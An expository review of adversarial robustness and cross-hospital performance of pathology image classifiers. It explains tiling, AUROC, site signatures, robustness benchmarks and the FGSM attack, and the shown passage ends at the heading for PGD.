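# Adversarial robustness of pathology image classifiers trained at one institution and tested at another

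## Slides, tiles, classifiers and adversarial changes

Computational pathology uses computer methods, mostly neural networks, to read digitised slides of human tissue. Its classifiers take an image of a stained section and predict whether the sample contains cancer, which kind it is, or how the patient is likely to fare. Some of this technology has reached the clinic. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a slide-scanning system from Philips in 2017 and a prostate cancer detection tool from Paige in 2021 (Tan-Garcia, Chua and Leow, 2025, *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence*).

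A pathology image classifier can make errors on slides from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, because laboratories stain and scan slides differently. It can also make errors when someone deliberately alters an image, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues ran the main experiment combining these two problems in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022). They trained classifiers on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American archive, and attacked them on slides from hospitals in Aachen and Bern. Each set of test slides came from a single hospital, but the training data did not come from a single institution, because TCGA pools material from many.

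### From tissue to a patient's score

A slide is made from tissue removed in a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff fix the tissue in formalin, slice it with a microtome, stain the slices and cover them with glass (Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Computational pathology*). The standard stain is haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue to purple and most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at up to 40-fold magnification, producing a whole-slide image that commonly measures 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to Tan-Garcia and colleagues.

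A slide image is too large for an ordinary network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each tile was about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A section 25 millimetres square would yield about 9,500 of them. Many would show bare glass or blurred tissue, so the pipeline used an edge detector to drop tiles with too few sharp edges. It then drew 100 of the remaining tiles at random from each slide, which means the classification of a large section depends on a small sample of its tissue.

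The next step is colour normalisation, because staining strength varies between laboratories. If one hospital contributed most of the training cases of a disease, the network may learn to identify the disease by that hospital's shade of pink. *Artificial intelligence-based epigenomic, transcriptomic and histologic signatures of tobacco use*, a study that used TCGA slides, describes this danger. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues applied the Macenko method, which estimates the colours of the two stains in an image and maps them onto a common reference. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* omitted colour normalisation.

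Training also needs labels. In the TCGA experiment, each slide had a single label taken from the original pathology report, and every tile inherited it. Weak labels like these spare pathologists the work of outlining tumours by hand, but some are wrong for individual tiles. For example, a patch of healthy kidney on a slide labelled "clear cell carcinoma" enters training as an example of clear cell carcinoma. Hölscher and Bülow (2024) note in *Decoding pathology* that the problem is worst when only a small part of the slide contains cancer. The method relies on the correctly labelled tiles to outweigh the others.

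At test time the trained network gives each tile a score for every class, and the pipeline averages the tile scores over the slide. If five tiles have clear cell scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the slide's score is their mean, 0.6. The two low-scoring tiles may show normal tissue. The detector in *Weakly-supervised learning for lung carcinoma classification using deep learning* instead took the maximum over all tiles, which would be 0.9 here. The maximum suits a search for cancer, since one cancerous tile is enough to make the slide cancerous. Multiple instance learning, a common alternative to copying the slide's label to each tile, assigns the label to the collection of tiles as a whole, and many versions learn how much weight to give each tile in the average.

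The rule for combining tile scores affects how many tiles an attacker has to alter. If the slide's score is the average over 100 tiles, altering one tile moves it by at most 0.01. If it is the maximum tile score, one altered tile can make a healthy slide look cancerous, but hiding a real cancer requires lowering the score of every high-scoring tile.

### The networks

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Early filters respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as glands or clusters of nuclei. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN from the family introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). In this family, each block of layers computes a correction to its input instead of a fresh output, which makes very deep networks easier to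 train. The researchers trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and also tried 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also used BiT, a CNN closely related to ResNet50 but with more parameters and more pretraining data.

A vision transformer (ViT) divides its input into a grid of squares instead of sliding filters across it. It turns each square into a list of numbers, then uses an operation called attention to combine each square's numbers with those of every other square, near or far. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a ViT pretrained on enough data could match or beat the leading CNNs at classifying ordinary photographs. An input of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square is part of a tile cut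 from the slide, though some papers call both squares and tiles "patches".

A pathology foundation model is a large network pretrained on many slides, usually without diagnostic labels, to turn any tile into a list of features useful for many tasks. Virchow, an early example, was pretrained on 1.5 million slides, according to Hölscher and Bülow. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that users commonly freeze the foundation model's weights and train only a much smaller network, the aggregator, which combines the tile features into one prediction for the slide. This two-step design is still in use, for example in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, which compares foundation models across hospitals and scanners. The 2022 experiment uses the older design, in which a ResNet, BiT or ViT classifies each tile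 directly.

### Detection and subtyping

Hosseini and colleagues define detection as deciding whether a given feature, most often cancer, is present or absent. Subtyping sorts tissue already known to be cancerous by type. Patients' survival can vary greatly with the type. In an example from their survey, survival rates for two forms of the brain cancer glioma differ by more than 45%.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues studied only subtyping. Their main task was to classify renal cell carcinoma as clear cell, chromophobe or papillary. The second was to classify stomach cancer as intestinal or diffuse, excluding mixed and indeterminate cases. Neither classifier had a "no tumour" class, so a successful attack on the kidney classifier could make it label clear cell carcinoma as papillary, but not label cancer as healthy tissue.

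Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on detection in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*. They trained a small ResNet on breast tissue, labelling each tile positive if it held five or more tumour cells and negative if it held none, and excluding the doubtful tiles in between. They evaluated the model by cross-validation within one dataset and did not hold out a second hospital. Their success rates and those of the kidney experiment measure different things, so they are not interchangeable.

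### Measuring performance at a second hospital

An external test uses slides from an institution that supplied no training data. For the kidney task, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained on 897 TCGA patients and tested on 249 from Aachen. For the stomach task, they trained on 191 TCGA patients and tested on 249 from Bern. Site shift refers to the differences between the training and test images, including differences in staining, scanning, tissue preparation or the patients.

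The usual yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Take two patients who have a given subtype, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who do not, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a positive with a negative:

| Positive patient | Negative patient | Positive scores higher? |
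|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every positive patient scores below every negative one. Destroying the information in the image isn't enough to cause this, because the scores must still separate the true classes, but in reverse order.

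AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner halved all four scores in the example, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a hospital that classified patients with scores above 0.5 as positive would find no positives. A good AUROC in an external test therefore does not guarantee that a cut-off chosen at the first hospital will work at the second.

With three kidney subtypes, there is no single positive class. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report a micro-averaged AUROC, which in its usual form treats each combination of patient and subtype as a separate yes-or-no case and pools them. The 249 Aachen patients then make 747 cases, 249 of them positive. Because the cases are pooled, if one subtype is much more common than the others, a classifier that gave every patient the same high score for that subtype would have an AUROC above 0.5 without using the image.

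### Adversarial perturbations

A tile is a list x of pixel values. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values. The true class is y, the trained network is f, and f(x) is the network's class scores for the tile. The loss l(f(x), y) grows as the scores move away from the true class. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the true class, which is 0.11 when that score is 0.9 and 3.0 when it is 0.05.

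Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. In the notation of Foote and colleagues, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max over δ of l(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < C.

The change δ is the adversarial perturbation, and C limits its size. The subscript p specifies the measure of size, which can be the number of altered pixels, the average or root mean square of the changes, or the largest change at any pixel. Most attacks in this literature limit the largest change, and that limit is the attack strength ε. Every value of ε needs a stated pixel scale, because an ε of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1 is the same as 2.55 on values from 0 to 255.

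A tiny change at each pixel can overturn a confident classification because the effects of many small, coordinated changes add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 786,432 pixel values, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. Raising each value by 0.002 where its weight is positive and lowering it by 0.002 where the weight is negative increases the score by about 1.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.002. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the effects of small, coordinated changes also accumulate in them.

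Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so attack algorithms search for a good approximation. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the limit, but a failed attack does not rule one out.

How the search proceeds depends on what the attacker can access. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It concedes that this is a very strong assumption and says the main reason for such attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. The success rates of white-box attacks do not estimate how often hospitals will be attacked.

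A black-box attack does not require access to the target's parameters or gradients. The attacker may submit images, observe the confidence scores or, in a harder setting, only the final labels, and adjust the image by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the altered images against the real target. Access can also be partial. Researchers can obtain the weights of UNI, another pathology foundation model, so an attacker could have a hospital's exact feature extractor while knowing nothing about the aggregator that processes its output. In all these cases, the attacker must also be able to alter the image before it reaches the classifier.

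### Two different questions

An external test measures a model's average performance on images from another hospital. An adversarial attack tests the worst case, which is whether some permitted small change would make the model fail on a given image. Good results on one do not imply good results on the other. A different stain can shift nearly every pixel in a slide by far more than an attacker's ε and do little harm, because nobody chose the shift to raise the loss.

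Foote and colleagues propose adversarial attacks as an additional check on a model's robustness, because compression, rescanning and changes of stain or scanner all alter images slightly, and no test set can include every such variation. The argument is sound but limited. Ordinary variation is not chosen to make the model fail, so a classifier that fails under attack may still correctly classify every slide a hospital produces. Foote and colleagues treat a lack of adversarial robustness only as a warning that calls for further analysis.

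In the TCGA experiment, an attacked tile from Aachen differs from the training tiles both because it comes from Aachen and because it contains the adversarial change δ. Comparing results on the same slides with and without δ isolates the effect of the attack. Testing whether slides from an unfamiliar hospital are easier to attack than those from familiar hospitals would also require attacking TCGA slides held back from training.

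## Results at other hospitals without an attack

Two laboratories can produce visibly different images from sections of the same tumour. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces such differences to every stage of the work. Freezing a specimen leaves different artefacts from fixing it in formalin. The colour depends on the stain's formulation and how long the laboratory applies it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and compressing the image file adds more artefacts. Hospitals also serve different populations and see different mixtures of early and advanced disease.

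A classifier may fail at a new hospital because the images look unlike anything in its training data. It may also have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 malignant slides and 10 benign ones, and hospital B supplies 10 malignant and 90 benign. A network can label 90% of these slides correctly by ignoring the tissue and recognising only A's shade of stain. It will do just as well on slides held back from the same two hospitals, so an internal test won't reveal that the rule is useless at a third.

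### Site signatures in TCGA

Howard and colleagues looked for this problem in TCGA, using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. They trained a CNN to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. Its average one-vs-rest AUROC across hospitals ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical information about the patients averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients account for little of the CNN's performance. The image characteristics that identify a hospital are called its site signature.

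Colour normalisation weakened the signature but did not remove it. With every method tested, including the Macenko method that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues later used, the average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 in all six cancers. Normalisation made some simple colour statistics more alike across hospitals, but it had much less effect on measures of texture, which describe how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels.

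The researchers also made an artificial signature by taking slides from 69 patients at a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and digitally altering the staining of 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUROC was still 0.934 after the slides were converted to normalised greyscale.

Recognising the hospital matters only if it affects the prediction a doctor wants. To test this, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, using two kinds of cross-validation. Standard cross-validation can put one hospital's slides in both the training and the validation data, while preserved-site cross-validation keeps each hospital's slides together, so the networks are always validated on hospitals they were not trained on. The AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with the preserved-site split, and the change for individual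 features ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features the networks could predict with the standard split, 20 were no longer detectable with the preserved-site split.

The losses varied widely between features. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. The losses were much smaller for features with a clear basis in the tissue's structure. Performance in distinguishing lobular from ductal breast cancer hardly fell, and the AUROC for recognising mucinous bowel cancer fell from 0.788 to 0.712. Subtyping, the task in the TCGA attack experiment, therefore seems less exposed to this shortcut than predicting ancestry or survival.

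Howard and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of preserved-site validation. If a real biological association exists at only one hospital, the method discards it along with the false ones. The method also gives unstable results for rare mutations. For one such mutation, PIK3R1 in squamous lung cancer, the AUROC dropped from 0.614 to 0.386, well below chance.

A later study of TCGA, *Biased data, biased AI*, used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from DenseNet121, a CNN pretrained on non-medical images, identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, which has the same structure but was trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides, identified it with more than 86% accuracy. Training on cancer types evidently did not remove information about the hospital from the features.

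### Tumour detection on CAMELYON17

CAMELYON17 allows a direct comparison of internal and external accuracy. It is part of a public collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*). According to *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis*, CAMELYON17 contains 1,000 slides from five Dutch medical centres, and 50 of the slides have pixel-level tumour outlines. The task is detection, so the results do not apply directly to kidney or stomach subtyping.

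*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on data from unfamiliar sources, turned those 50 slides into a tile test. Each tile measures 96 by 96 pixels and counts as positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training tiles. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch on this split:

| Tiles | Source | Number | Accuracy |
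|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides, three hospitals | 302,436 | 0.968 |
| Internal test | The same 30 slides | 33,560 | 0.966 |
| External, fourth hospital | 10 slides | 34,904 | 0.787 |
| External, fifth hospital | 10 slides | 85,054 | 0.673 |

Half of the tiles in the training and test sets contain tumour, so guessing would get about 50% wrong. The network got 3.4% of the internal tiles wrong and 32.7% of those from the fifth hospital, an error rate nearly ten times as high.

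This test is close to a worst case for natural differences between hospitals. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), the fifth hospital is the test site because its staining and visual style are distinctive. Training varied the tiles only by flipping them, which does not prepare the network for new colours. The 85,054 test tiles come from only ten slides, so a few unusual slides could change the result.

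Accuracy also depends on a cut-off score, so these figures don't show whether the classifier's scores shifted overall at the fifth hospital or whether it was worse at telling tumour from normal tissue there.

The internal figure is also inflated. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which used the same benchmark, notes that the internal test tiles come from the same 30 slides as the training tiles. Tiles from the same slide share a patient, a stain batch and a scan. Some of the apparent loss between hospitals may therefore also occur on new slides from the same hospital.

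### New slides from the same hospital

In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) measured that loss between slides. They divided nine prostate biopsy slides, from nine patients at Radboud in the Netherlands, into 2,770 tiles. Each tile was either benign or showed Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. Pathologists use these patterns to grade prostate cancer by the structure of its glands, and the distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

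Seven pathology foundation models turned the tiles into features. A classifier then gave each test tile the most common label among its five nearest reference tiles in feature space. In the within-slide test, 80% of a slide's tiles were reference tiles and the other 20% were test tiles. In the cross-slide test, the reference tiles came from eight slides and the test tiles from the ninth.

Every model was less accurate across slides than within them. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate, at 0.796 within slides and 0.597 across them. Phikon's accuracy fell the most, from 0.746 to 0.477. The features also identified the slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For Virchow2, the published gap is 0.202, but the published accuracies, 0.718 and 0.472, differ by 0.246.

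The slides differ in their mixture of patterns as well as their appearance, so changes in appearance do not explain the whole gap. Based on the published tile counts, always predicting "pattern 4" would average about 0.46 across the nine slides. Predicting each slide's most common pattern would average about 0.55 without using the tile images. Unlike a cross-slide classifier, a within-slide classifier can learn which pattern is common on its slide. The weakest cross-slide results, at 0.472, are barely better than always predicting "pattern 4".

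Nine slides are too few to rank models firmly, and the benchmark covers only one hospital. It still gives a reason to distrust any internal accuracy measured with tiles from the same slide in both training and testing, as the CAMELYON17 figure was.

### PathoROB and the robustness index

In June 2026, Jonah Kömen, Edwin de Jong and colleagues published the PathoROB benchmark in *Nature Communications*. It uses about 100,000 tiles from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres to test whether foundation models, which learn from far more slides than the networks in Howard and colleagues' study, still carry a site signature. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed the benchmark with the company Aignostics and others, all 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits. Their features predicted the hospital of origin with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a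 classifier built on such features confidently labelled a malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, asks whether tiles with similar features tend to share a tissue type or a hospital. For each tile, the procedure finds the k tiles with the most similar features and counts only two kinds of neighbour:

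- SO: the same biological class, from another hospital.
- OS: another biological class, from the same hospital.

Neighbours that match the tile in both respects, or in neither, say nothing about which factor dominates. The index pools the counts over all tiles:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

The score is 0 when all the counted neighbours share only the tile's hospital, and 1 when they all share only its tissue class. For example, a tumour tile from hospital A might have eleven neighbours, of which seven are tumour tiles from A, three are tumour tiles from B and one is a normal tile from A. The seven match on both class and hospital, so they are not counted. The three from B count as SO (same class, other hospital) and the normal tile counts as OS (other class, same hospital), so this tile alone would give a score of 3/4, or 0.75.

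*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced an older measure with the same name. According to *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), it is the number of neighbours of the same class divided by the number from the same hospital. The tile above has ten neighbours of the same class and eight from the same hospital, so its ratio is 1.25. Unlike PathoROB's index, this ratio can exceed 1. The paper that introduced it used this ratio when it reported that only Virchow2 scored above 1, so its values are not comparable with PathoROB's.

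Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, recomputed the newer index on PathoROB's CAMELYON tiles. They also measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the tissue class and the hospital from each model's features. A selection of their results shows how widely the models differ:

| Model | Accuracy for tumour or normal | Accuracy for hospital | Robustness index | Share of tiles that count |
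|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 38.3% |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 13.0% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 9.6% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 16.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 68.0% |

UNI and Virchow2 separate tumour from normal tissue almost equally well, but their robustness indices are 0.108 and 0.806 respectively. This difference would not be visible from accuracy alone when hospitals are mixed in training and testing. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary images, as a control. It recognises tumour less well than the pathology models but has a higher robustness index than many of them.

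The last column shows a weakness in the index, which leaves out the many tiles with neither an SO nor an OS neighbour among their eleven nearest. For the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested, only 10% to 46% of the CAMELYON tiles count, so each model's score comes from a different subset. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that covers every tile. To calculate it, they search outward from each tile until they find neighbours of both kinds, then compare the distances. The margin is positive when matching tissue from other hospitals is closer. It ranks the models much as the index does, but it also shows variation within each model. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of tiles had a margin of zero or below, and for Hibou-L 99.3% did.

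The index also depends heavily on the dataset. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report 0.019 for Phikon-v2 on the CAMELYON tiles, 0.619 on TCGA tiles and 0.768 on a third collection. On the CAMELYON tiles, its features clustered by scanner. Slides from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the other two centres, each with a different scanner model, formed one cluster each. Trials of defences show that fine-tuning can weaken this pattern considerably.

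### Raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis

If a foundation model's features identify the hospital, a classifier built on them can use that information, but this helps it predict the diagnosis only when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) increased this correlation in steps and measured the effect on whole-slide predictions.

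They measured the correlation by Cramér's V. With two classes and two hospitals,

V = √(χ² / M),

where M is the number of training slides, and χ² measures how far the count for each pairing of class and hospital departs from the count expected if the two were independent. Suppose each hospital supplies 100 slides, with 75 malignant at A and 25 malignant at B. Independence would put 50 slides in each of the four groups, so χ² is 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V is √(50/200) = 0.5. At V = 0 the hospital gives no clue to the diagnosis. At V = 1 all malignant slides come from one hospital and all benign slides from the other, and nothing in the labels tells the network which difference it should learn.

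The experiment covered four tasks with slides from two centres each: skin tumours, lymph node metastases, breast cancer subtypes and lung cancer subtypes. For each task the researchers trained at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, always with the same number of slides, and kept the test slides at V = 0. They used six frozen foundation models and two aggregators, ABMIL and TransMIL, and repeated each setting with ten random training samples in each of five folds.

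Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, fell as V rose across models and tasks. Carretero and colleagues summarise each curve by the area beneath it. A classifier that fell in a straight line from 90% to 50% would score 70, the same as one that stayed at 70% throughout, so the area does not separate ordinary accuracy from resistance to the shortcut.

CONCH with ABMIL had the highest average score over the four tasks, 85.0, and Kaiko with TransMIL had the lowest, 65.3. On the two subtyping tasks, the vision-language models CONCH and KEEP, which learned from both images and text, scored between 81 and 91, while the other four models scored between 59 and 69. KEEP's advantage disappeared on lymph node metastases, where it scored 55 with one aggregator and 58 with the other. Although Virchow2 was among the best models by robustness index, it averaged only 72.2 with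 ABMIL and 70.5 with TransMIL. ComBat, a correction that removes each hospital's average shift and scale from the features, lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations.

The poor subtyping scores seem to contradict Howard and colleagues, who saw little loss for tissue subtypes. The two studies used different networks, and Howard and colleagues kept the correlations already present in TCGA, whereas Carretero and colleagues made them as strong as possible. Carretero and colleagues also used small samples (the breast task had only 39 lobular slides in all), which may have made the networks more likely to rely on differences between hospitals. Even when a subtype is plainly visible in the tissue, a network may still learn to recognize the hospital if the hospital predicts the subtype in the training data.

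### Stable grading across Swedish regions

Classifiers do not always perform much worse at other hospitals. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, tested GleasonAI, a prostate grading system, on 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 patients in 14 Swedish regions. A core is the thin cylinder of tissue that a biopsy needle removes. Doctors collected the cores between 1998 and 2015 at sites that supplied none of the training data. The training set had 61,483 slides from three clinical cohorts that included several laboratories and scanners. GleasonAI uses a CNN to extract features from tiles, and its developers trained the CNN and the aggregator together instead of freezing the CNN.

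GleasonAI assigned each core a grade from 0 for benign to 5 for the most aggressive cancer. The researchers compared these grades with a pathologist's using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa was 0.86 overall and between 0.79 and 0.92 in individual regions. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across five collection periods, so the age of the slides made little difference. When the researchers ran the same test with UNI and Virchow2 as frozen feature extractors, agreement declined on the older slides.

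The benign cores, which make up 60% of the total and are easier to classify, raise the overall kappa considerably. On malignant cores alone, kappa was 0.71 in one of the study's two datasets and 0.68 in the other, and it ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across regions. Pathologists also disagree about these grades. On a set of difficult cores, three pathologists scored 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67 for agreement with one another, and GleasonAI scored 0.62 for agreement with them. GleasonAI's lower kappa on malignant cores therefore does not necessarily mean that it failed to adapt to new hospitals.

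Ji and colleagues scanned every slide on the same scanner model, so the study covers differences in tissue preparation, staining and storage, but not in scanning. GleasonAI's estimated probabilities of cancer were systematically too high, although its grades did not depend on a cut-off for those probabilities.

The *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* benchmark varied the scanner, with mixed results. Its ten foundation models still performed well at detecting whether a whole slide contained tumour. They clearly lost performance when classifying individual tiles into several tissue types, and validation on data from mixed sources had hidden this loss. The task and the training data seem to matter as much as the change of hospital. The CAMELYON17 network was trained on 30 slides and classified single tiles, while GleasonAI was trained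 on two thousand times as many slides and combined many tiles to assign each grade.

### Natural variation and the worst permitted change

An external test, however large, includes only one version of each tile, the one produced when a laboratory prepared and scanned the tissue. If a classifier made no errors on 3,000 independently drawn tiles, its error rate on similar tiles would probably be below 0.1%, but that estimate does not cover tiles altered by an attacker. A 512-pixel tile has 786,432 values, and an attacker who may raise or lower each by one step on the 0 to 255 scale, or leave it unchanged, can choose from 3 to the power of 786,432 versions of the tile.

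Results on foundation models suggest that resistance to site shift poorly predicts resistance to attack. Filiot and colleagues list a robustness index and an adversarial attack score (lower is better) for ten models before fine-tuning. H-Optimus-0 has a high average robustness index, 0.811, and the worst attack score, 42.1. Phikon has a lower index, 0.476, but a better attack score, 32.2. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.2. A negative correlation is expected if the two kinds of robustness go together, but one this weak could easily be chance with only ten models. Fine-tuning against site shift improved both scores in all ten, so the two kinds of robustness may still share some causes.

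## The attack algorithms

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran six attack algorithms to make their kidney classifiers predict any wrong subtype, rather than a particular one. The last two columns of this table give the seconds each attack took per tile.

| Attack | Information it uses | Method | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Gradient | One step | 0.08 | 0.19 |
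| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Gradient | Many small steps | 2.51 | 4.36 |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Class scores and gradients | Search for the nearest decision boundary | 4.10 | 5.09 |
| Square | Class scores | Random square-shaped changes | 31.56 | 30.16 |
| AutoAttack | Class scores and gradients | Several attacks on the same tile | 5.30 | 6.74 |
| AdvDrop | Gradient | Removal of image detail | 5.10 | 3.46 |

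### Measuring the size of a change

There are four common measures of the size of a perturbation δ:

- L0 counts the values that change at all.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change.

If four values change by 0.003, −0.004, 0 and 0, then L0 is 2, L1 is 0.007, L2 is 0.005 and L∞ is 0.004.

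The choice of measure determines what kind of change an attacker may make. A colour tile of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, two very different changes to such a tile compare as follows:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.0015 | 150,528 | 225.8 | 0.58 | 0.0015 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

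A small L∞ limit allows a faint change across the whole tile, while a small L0 limit allows a drastic change to a few pixels. Measured by L2, the single white pixel is the larger of the two changes, although it leaves the other 50,175 pixels untouched.

For every attack except AdvDrop, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues set the attack strength ε to 0.00025, 0.00075, 0.0015 and 0.1. On the 0 to 1 scale, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image file are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. The three smaller strengths are less than half of that, so changes this small may not survive being saved in such a file.

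### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of the six attacks. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss at the original tile, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ l(f(x), y)).

The attacker needs the network's parameters and the tile's correct label y to calculate the gradient. One forward pass through the network gives the loss and one backward pass gives the gradient, so the attack takes a fraction of a second.

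FGSM discards the size of each gradient entry because an L∞ limit applies to every value separately. Even a value that only slightly affects the loss can change by the full ε without reducing how much the others can change. Under an L2 limit, the combined size of the changes is restricted, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 variant that divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, so the values with the most influence on the loss change the most.

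FGSM's effect is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, whose score s = w·x + b is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The sign of s decides the class. With n input values and weights of mean absolute size m, FGSM moves the score by exactly ε · m · n. Take a 224 by 224 colour tile and invented weights with a mean absolute size of 0.01. With ε = 0.0015, the score moves by

0.0015 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 2.26,

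although no pixel value moves by more than 0.0015. A tile with a score of 1 ends at −1.26 and changes class. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its probability for the original class falls from 0.73 to 0.22.

The number of input values matters as much as ε. A tile of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so with the same average weight its score would move by only 0.18. Real networks may not keep the same average weight as the input grows, so this doesn't prove that larger tiles are easier to attack.

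No change within the L∞ limit does more damage to a linear classifier than FGSM's, provided it keeps the pixel values within their allowed range. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale. This ε is far larger than those used in the kidney experiment.

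A deep network is not linear, and its gradient describes its behavior only near the original tile. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the sum above to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The explanation requires the original image and its FGSM version to lie in the same region, but they lay in different regions. The path in the FGSM direction also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

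FGSM can still succeed on such a network, since a path with many slight bends may end up roughly in the direction of the first gradient. But a larger ε may not help much. According to the survey, FGSM gave an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet photographs for every ε from 2 to 32, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale. The error rate probably varied so little because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide far from that image.

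### PGD

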